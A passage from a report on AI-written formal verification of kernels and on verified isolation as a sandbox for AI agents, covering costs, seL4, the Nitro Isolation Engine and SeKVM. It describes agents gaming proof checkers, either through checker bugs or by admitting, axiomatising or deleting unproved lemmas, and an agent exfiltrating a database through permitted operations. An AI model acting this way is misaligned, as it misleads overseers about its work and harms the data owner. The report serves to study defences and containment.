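A bigger difference is that a kernel carries its state from one system call to the next, whereas a fuzz test starts afresh, reads one input and exits. A kernel's proof therefore needs invariants that hold across the whole kernel, and these took more than half of the work specific to seL4. A loop invariant involves a few variables in one function, but a wrong guess at a kernel invariant can break hundreds of lemmas.

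A kernel also uses parts of the hardware that ordinary programs never touch, including page tables, interrupts and privileged registers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes how much work it can take to verify even an ordinary program. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved a security property of a complete Linux program on x86. Before such a program runs its own first line, the standard C library executes about ten times as many different instructions as the simpler library and processor in Anthropic's project. One string-comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on x86, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V.

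Zellic and V12's theorem assumes that nothing outside the process interferes with it and that the kernel grants its memory requests. A proof of isolation has to establish the first assumption. AI-written proofs about applications therefore depend on the kernel, and are more valuable if the kernel is also verified.

Concurrency is a smaller gap in AI-written proofs than it used to be. Zellic and V12's model covers only single-threaded programs, but Aria's success with Iris shows that a model can handle lemmas about threads that share memory. Multicore kernels need many such lemmas.

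### Specifications still need people

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this kind of expertise, but others report the same. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the company formalised a cryptographic protocol, most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. Reviewing a complete protocol can require someone to read a thousand lines of Lean, but the company found this much easier than checking the arguments by hand.

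Someone who knows the subject has to do this reading, because Isabelle can confirm that Claude proved the formal statement but not that the statement matches the paper. Traytel chose a theorem from an unfamiliar field on purpose, to avoid the temptation to interfere, and admits to being in no position to discuss the mathematics.

AI can write specifications too. ScienceToStartup, summarising a 2026 study, reports that Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. A stricter automatic test, which compares each specification with a reference, also accepted 81.3%. The gap between the two figures shows that it can be hard to tell whether a specification is right, even when the problem comes with a description of what the code should do. For a new kernel, people must first decide what it should do.

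A kernel team would have to review only the abstract specification, the security properties, the hardware model and the list of assumptions. It would not have to review seL4's middle layer, the executable specification, because if an AI wrote that layer and got it wrong, one of the two refinement proofs would fail.

Google DeepMind's team tried one cheap way to test a specification. According to Schock, the team put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the copy was insecure. If the system had still proved the copy secure, the specification would have been too weak. A kernel team could do the same with bugs it has already fixed, though this only tests for the kinds of bugs the team knows about.

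Klein and colleagues forecast that a new kernel like seL4 would take eight person-years, including about two for design and coding. If AI did all of the proof work, the design and coding would remain, along with the four months that the abstract specification took. That makes roughly two and a half person-years, about two-thirds less than the forecast. This estimate leaves out review time, which will be longer if people haven't learned the specification's weak points by trying to prove things about it. But coding agents could reduce the two years of design and coding.

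### Hardware models and checking time

Building hardware models has become faster as well. Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and published their x86 model, with the first proofs, on 30 October, using AI under expert guidance. But the proof checker doesn't check whether the model matches the hardware, so people have to compare it with the processor's manual or test it against a real chip. An AI-written proof based on the same assumptions would have missed seL4's cache bug too.

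Leip describes such a model as a one-off cost that many proofs can share. This holds for programs that run on the same processor, but the seL4 team has had to adapt its machine model for every port. For now, the theorem applies only to the exact type of processor in the developers' virtual machine.

Proofs also take time to check. A full check of seL4's proofs, more than a million lines, took over six hours in 2023. At that rate, 180 million lines would take about 45 days on one machine. Many machines can share the work, and a change to one library does not require rechecking the other 122. But checking the 600,000 lines for a single program would still take more than three hours, a noticeable delay for developers who make several changes a day.

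Even generating proof obligations from code can be slow. Lean's developers said in June 2026 that doing this inside a proof assistant had not yet scaled, in either Rocq or Lean. The projects of that autumn handled programs with thousands of instructions, so teams can get past the problem, though perhaps partly by spending more on computing.

### The checker needs upkeep as well

Kleppmann argues that an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past the checker, because the checker is a small program that is itself verified. That was too optimistic for Lean in 2026, when its checker was found to have soundness bugs, which allow a checker to accept a proof of a false statement. Verified checkers for Lean followed after these bugs were found.

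Bugs in a proof checker matter more when an AI writes the proofs. People who write a proof in good faith seldom run into one, because they are trying to follow a valid argument. A model in a loop tries one version after another and stops at the first that the checker accepts, even if a bug is the only reason it passes. A second checker from a different team reduces the risk, since the same bad proof would have to pass both. But someone then has to update both checkers whenever the prover's language changes.

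An agent can also leave a lemma unproved without exploiting any bug. In Rocq, developers can use the command "Admitted" to accept a lemma without a proof and come back to it later. An agent could use this command, add the lemma as an axiom, or quietly delete the lemma from the file. Kan and colleagues had to build rules into their system to block all three, and every team that uses an agent needs something similar. Their statement that with a checker "trust is free" leaves out this work.

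### Would AI make re-proving cheaper?

For an existing kernel such as seL4, repairing proofs matters more than writing the first ones. Lean's developers have claimed in a talk that Lean proofs can adapt when programmers rewrite the code, which would help kernel teams a great deal. That claim is weak evidence, though, and none of the studies described here measured how well a model repairs a proof after the code changes. Their results do give some idea of where AI would help.

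AI-written proofs should help most with local optimisations, which leave a function's lemma unchanged and require only a new proof. Aria did almost exactly this 4,257 times, each time finding a new proof of a fixed statement. If an agent can do overnight what took seL4's verifiers two to three days, computing time would replace most of the person-year that routine repairs might take each year.

AI-written proofs are also promising for ports to other processors, where much of the work is proving familiar facts again in a slightly different setting. Aria did similar work when it proved the Lean versions of lemmas from Iris.

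When a change affects the invariants, as the scheduler redesign did, somebody first has to work out which new invariant the kernel needs. Models are already good at proving the rest, hundreds of lemmas like the one about swapping capabilities. If these lemmas took up most of the nine person-months spent on the scheduler, AI could save most of that time, but Klein and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of work.

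Finding the invariant may also be harder when an AI has written the proof. A team that has never read its own proofs lacks the knowledge that helped seL4's verifiers simplify patches, and would have to rely on the AI to explain why a change fails.

AI-written proofs can also be harder to maintain. In one example from Kan and colleagues, the human proof handled all the routine goals with a single command. Aria's first version handled them one by one in a fixed order, so it would break if a later change added or moved a goal. A second agent tries to make such proofs shorter and less likely to break, and in this example its version was about as short as the human one. It gets only two rounds, after which Aria keeps the proof as it is.

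A team could also have a model write a new proof after each change instead of maintaining the old one. This makes sense if computing is cheap and the model succeeds every time. If the model fails just before a release, the engineers have to repair a proof that none of them has read.

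## Could verified isolation become the default for AI agents?

Partly verified isolation is already the default on one kind of cloud server. Since June 2026, Amazon Web Services has used it to keep customers apart on all the virtual machines it rents out on its Graviton5 processors. It doesn't separate agents that one customer runs inside the same virtual machine. Separating those agents usually still depends on Linux. Verifying that inner boundary would cost little per machine if the verified layer stayed small, so missing features and incompatibility are bigger obstacles than money.

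### What agents run on today

An AI agent usually needs two kinds of server. The language model runs on machines with accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs). The code that the agent writes or downloads runs in a sandbox, normally on an ordinary server with many processor cores.

The simplest sandbox is a container, where the agent's system calls go straight to the host's kernel. Any part of that kernel the agent can reach is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary.

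gVisor, the imitation Linux kernel that Agent Sandbox offers, makes a smaller set of calls to the host, so an attacker normally needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host kernel. But gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for every program to work, and the extra step slows down system calls.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel. AWS's Firecracker is a well-known program for running microVMs. Edera, which sells a competing product, explains that such programs generally run on KVM, a module in the host's Linux kernel. When the agent's code opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the system call. When the guest needs its virtual disk or network card, the processor stops the guest and returns control to KVM, which passes the request to Firecracker.

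MicroVMs are becoming more common. *Virtual Machines, Agentic AI and the Mix of Workloads* (Lawson, 2026) reports a survey of 492 practitioners. 20% said their organisations isolated AI workloads with microVMs, and 30% said their organisations planned to in the following year. The figures for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a virtual machine's memory from the host, were 12% and 26%. Broadcom, which sells virtual machine software, sponsored the survey.

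The table lists the code in a microVM stack and the closest verified equivalent of each part.

| Part of the stack | Lines of code | Closest verified counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's Linux kernel | up to 20 million | none, but isolation between virtual machines doesn't depend on it |
| Firecracker | about 50,000 | none |
| KVM and the host's Linux kernel | more than 2 million | SeKVM's core (3,800 lines) |
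| Processor, firmware and devices | | none; the proofs assume that the hardware works |

The 20 million lines cover the whole Linux source. The SeKVM team's figure of two million presumably leaves out drivers and processor types that a given server doesn't need. Firecracker's developers gave its size in 2020.

SeKVM's core can be this small because its theorem holds even if an attacker controls everything outside the core. A program like Firecracker could therefore stay unverified too.

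However, this theorem suits protecting cloud customers better than containing agents, because it covers only the virtual machines' data and doesn't protect the host from a virtual machine. An agent that took over the host's Linux kernel couldn't read other virtual machines' data, but it might shut them down or use the host's network connection.

### What cloud providers have shipped

AWS's hypervisor, Nitro, had much the same problem as KVM. The code that kept virtual machines apart was mixed with device drivers and business logic, and nobody had designed it for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how AWS moved the isolation code into a small new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and took privileges away from the rest of the hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides when to create,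 schedule or move a virtual machine, but anything that touches the machine's data has to go through the engine, which checks each request.

The developers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust, called μRust, and defined the meaning of μRust programs in Isabelle/HOL. μRust omits features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses which function to call while it is running. They proved that if a function's precondition holds, the function always finishes without a runtime error and meets its postcondition.

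These specifications can be long even for trivial cases. For example, a virtual processor may send the engine a request to switch itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error code AlreadyOn and changes nothing. The formal specification must also describe the earlier checks and state that the rest of the system stays the same.

To show confidentiality, the team proved that if an observer can't tell two states apart before a step, the observer can't tell them apart afterwards. Suppose machines A and B both have 0 in their public registers, but A has 0 in its private register and B has 1. A program then sets the public register to 1 if the private one contains 1. The proof would fail for this program because the public registers now differ, revealing the private value to anyone who reads them. This method catches leaks through memory and registers, but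 it catches leaks through timing only if the model includes time.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on it, list the parts they have verified:

- the core calls for managing virtual machines;
- power management for guests, and various utility calls;
- some of the handling of aborts, which occur when, for example, a guest accesses memory it has no right to.

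AWS still has to verify the management of PCI devices, such as network cards and accelerators, and the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* adds that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Most of the Nitro hypervisor and part of the isolation engine are outside the proof, so AWS's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is too broad.

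In one advance over seL4, the engine runs on processors with 192 cores. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the team proved the engine's locks and other concurrency primitives correct separately, using Iris and Verus. Amazon Science left discussion of other concurrent code to later articles, so the result is hard to compare with mC2's multicore proof.

According to AWS's announcements, the engine's proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in June 2026. The announcements don't give the size of the engine's code or the amount of labour the proof took. Writing 330,000 lines of proof would take 22 person-years at the seL4 team's pace and seven at the mC2 team's. That suggests a cost of roughly $2 million to $6 million, though lines of proof are a poor guide to effort across teams.

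Outsiders can already use the team's general proof library, AutoCorrode. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Until it does, customers have to rely on AWS's account of what the theorems mean.

Fastly, another cloud company, has used a different kind of verified isolation. It runs customers' programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format designed for sandboxing. A tool called VeriWasm checks that each program can't reach memory belonging to another customer or to the platform. *Research Statement*, by one of the tool's developers, explains that VeriWasm breaks isolation into many local properties, which it can check automatically. Nobody has to write a new proof for each program. But developers have to compile their software to WebAssembly first, so this approach doesn't suit an agent that downloads and runs arbitrary Linux programs.

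### What a verified layer would cost

At the $350 per line that Heiser and colleagues give for seL4's verification, an isolation layer of 10,000 lines would cost $3.5 million.

A layer of 100,000 lines would cost $35 million if the price per line stayed the same. But proof effort seems to grow with the square of the specification's size. If the specification grows in step with the code, ten times as much code needs 100 times as much proof:

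*$3.5 million × (100,000 ÷ 10,000)² = $350 million*

| | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines, same price per line | 100,000 lines, quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $3.5 million | $35 million | $350 million |
| Per machine, for 1,000 machines | $3,500 | $35,000 | $350,000 |
| Per machine, for 100,000 machines | $35 | $350 | $3,500 |
| Per machine, for 1 million machines | $3.50 | $35 | $350 |
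| Total if AI cuts the cost by 90% | $0.35 million | $3.5 million | $35 million |

The proof also needs upkeep. If this takes two person-years annually, at the roughly $250,000 per person-year that the $350 figure implies, it adds $2.5 million over five years and brings the total cost of the small layer to $6 million. That is $12 per machine per year for a provider with 100,000 machines, which is negligible next to the price of a server. A company with only 1,000 machines would pay $1,200 per machine per year, so it would probably want to share a layer with others.

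With quadratic growth, verifying the large layer would take about 1,400 person-years, or 14 years for a team of 100. By then, the servers it was meant for would be long out of use. Dividing the layer into ten independent parts of equal size would bring the cost back to $35 million. If describing how the parts interact added 50% to the total specification, the cost would be about $79 million.

If AI cut the cost of proofs by 90%, it would save about $3 million on the small layer (10,000 lines) and $315 million on the large one (100,000 lines), assuming proof cost grows with the square of code size. People would still have to write and review the specification, and that cost probably grows roughly in proportion to its length. seL4's abstract specification took four months to write. Scaled by code size, that work would cost about $0.1 million for the small layer and $1 million for the large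 one. If careful review took five times as long as writing, the two together would cost $0.6 million and $6 million.

With proofs that cheap, specifying the small layer would cost more than proving it correct. Any big cloud provider could afford the large layer, and the layer's developers would have less reason to omit features to keep the proof short. These figures exclude computing costs and the work of modelling the hardware.

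### Why free proofs have not been enough

The history of seL4 also suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. Anyone can download the kernel and its proofs for free, and companies have used it in autonomous military aircraft and electric cars. Yet Heiser and colleagues write that seL4 is still not widely deployed more than a decade after its verification.

They mainly blame how little the kernel does for developers. For example, seL4 leaves ordinary programs to manage all physical memory, including the memory the kernel itself uses. This makes isolation easier to reason about. But a program that manages memory needs data structures such as page tables, which themselves take up memory, and developers easily get this wrong. Heiser and colleagues call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" and report that several companies seem to have abandoned their seL4 projects after a few years.

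*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives lack of adoption, missing tools and high costs as three reasons why verification remains rare. It includes hypervisors among the software most worth verifying.

The missing features matter even more for agent servers, which typically need several cores and hardware virtualisation, and many of which use x86 processors. seL4's proofs cover only one core, and on x86 they cover neither virtualisation nor the security properties. More funding could shorten some of these delays, but even a fully funded team would need years, during which server hardware would keep changing.

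AWS avoided much of this because it designs the processor, the hypervisor and the server hardware. It could therefore verify isolation for one platform and leave everything else to the existing hypervisor. A provider that buys its processors and network cards has less control over what its proofs must cover.

### Verifying the whole stack

In 2026, Irving and co-authors examined this question with formal-methods experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes their aim as finding out whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". The answer depends largely on how much of that infrastructure one tries to verify.

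Galois, which sells verification services, argues in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* for proofs at every level, including compilers, operating systems and the changes that AI agents make to them. Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe AI, believes that formal models are the only practical way to be sure that attackers can't get through software, cryptography or hardware. He expects AI to make formal proofs fast and cheap. *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) calls for verification to become a national mission.

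Their best argument is that every proof rests on assumptions about the layers below it, and attackers can look for flaws there instead. seL4's cache bug was one such flaw. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* adds that the threat of superintelligent AI could make "arbitrarily paranoid amounts of hardening" worth paying for.

Some evidence suggests that AI has changed the economics of verification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist used a fleet of AI agents for research and engineering, with a proof checker testing every mathematical claim. The author measured the costs and concluded that verification made the work more productive because it made the agents' output usable. But this is one expert's experience, and the author doesn't claim it applies to anyone else.

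Linux is the hardest test for this position. Galois' *High Voltage* announces an AI-assisted attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up connections for WireGuard, an encrypted networking system. RAND, an American research organisation, funds the project. Those lines are about 0.006% of the Linux source, so even a complete success would leave nearly all of the kernel unverified.

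Replacing Linux also has problems. Heiser and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to write all device drivers from scratch. Dividing an existing system into components has also made it slower. SawMill, an attempt to split Linux into components isolated by a microkernel, reduced file system throughput by about 18%. In another modular system, the Flux OSKit, network throughput fell by 13% and latency rose by 45%. LionsOS has avoided such losses with a new design, but so far only for embedded systems.

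A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* responds to such difficulties by arguing that engineers should design systems whose safety people can verify, rather than try to verify existing ones. The commenter concedes that the transition is likely to be "very challenging".

A commodity GPU is a complex accelerator with its own memory and firmware, and a complete proof would have to cover all of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a purpose-built device for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a device would be simpler than a GPU, so it might be easier to verify.

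RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies the same idea to whole buildings. The proposed data centres would run trained models behind strict partitions and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, with formally verified protocols between the partitions. RAND considers them feasible with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response because the design requires fixed software and limited connectivity. Most agents couldn't work under those restrictions, since they install packages, write new programs and use the internet.

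### Verifying only a small core

AWS and the SeKVM team chose to verify only the code that enforces isolation, and the cost model supports this choice. According to Columbia Engineering (2021), SeKVM was the first real-world multiprocessor system proved both correct and secure.

Existing programs run unchanged under this approach because each agent keeps an ordinary Linux kernel inside its virtual machine. Programs built only for x86 still need recompiling, because Graviton5 and the processors SeKVM runs on use the Arm architecture.

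Performance looks acceptable, though nobody has published a separate figure for the Nitro Isolation Engine's overhead. InfoQ (2026) reports that the database ClickHouse ran 36% faster on Graviton5 than on the previous generation. The engine is always on, so this result presumably includes its overhead. Most of the gain must come from the new chip, however, so the comparison shows only that verified isolation didn't prevent a large improvement.

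Drivers can stay outside the core, but the core must control which memory each device can reach. Many devices read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. If a driver could point a network card at another virtual machine's memory, isolation would fail even with correct page tables. This makes AWS's unfinished proofs about PCI devices important.

Accelerators raise the same problem, and their onboard memory adds another. The core can assign a GPU to one virtual machine and restrict the GPU's access to main memory. But the GPU's own memory may still contain data from its previous user, and clearing it depends on firmware that the core's proof doesn't cover. Most agent sandboxes can avoid this because the model runs elsewhere and the sandbox needs no GPU, but agents that train models or run scientific simulations do need one.

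Verified isolation between one customer's agents would require companies to change how they use virtual machines. If a company rents one Graviton5 virtual machine and runs 100 agents in containers on it, all 100 share a Linux kernel. AWS's proof covers the isolation between these agents and other customers, but not the isolation between the agents themselves. Giving each agent its own rented virtual machine would extend the verified boundary to all of them, but would use more memory and make agents slower to start. A verified core under Firecracker would be more efficient, but no provider has announced one.

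### Patching and layered defences

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds accepts verification as an important part of a portfolio but warns against exaggerating how many problems it can solve. He is writing about AI safety in general, but applied to isolation, his view supports spending most of the money on timely software patches, safer programming languages, monitoring and several independent barriers.

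In 2017, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database listed 217 Linux kernel flaws that allowed exploits such as privilege escalation or denial of service. About two-thirds stemmed from using an unsafe programming language. Rewriting exposed code in Rust could remove many such flaws without a functional correctness proof.

A stronger reason to spend money elsewhere is that an agent can do harm without breaking isolation. Suppose a company gives an agent a password for its customer database and access to the internet. The agent can copy the database to an outside server using only operations that the company has allowed, and a verified kernel would carry out each of those operations correctly. Preventing this takes narrower permissions, monitoring and limits on network access.

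Layered defences are also practical because they work with existing drivers, GPUs and Linux programs, and companies can add them one at a time. Each layer slows the system somewhat, and gVisor can cause compatibility problems, but companies can choose the layers that suit their workload.

The weakness of these barriers is that nobody knows how many flaws remain in them. They may also be less independent than they look, since a container inside a microVM still relies on the host's Linux kernel if an attacker gets past the guest. AI makes these problems more serious because attackers can search hypervisors for flaws with models like Claude, which found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Patching helps only after somebody has found the flaw and users have installed the fix.

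A large provider can use both this approach and a verified core. AWS continues to test the Nitro Isolation Engine alongside the proofs, and Saidi points out that testing also covers parts that nobody has verified yet. A small core would cost about $6 million over five years, a small part of the security budget of a company with 100,000 servers. Smaller companies will probably get verified isolation only when a cloud provider includes it in the price or an open-source project maintains a core they can share.
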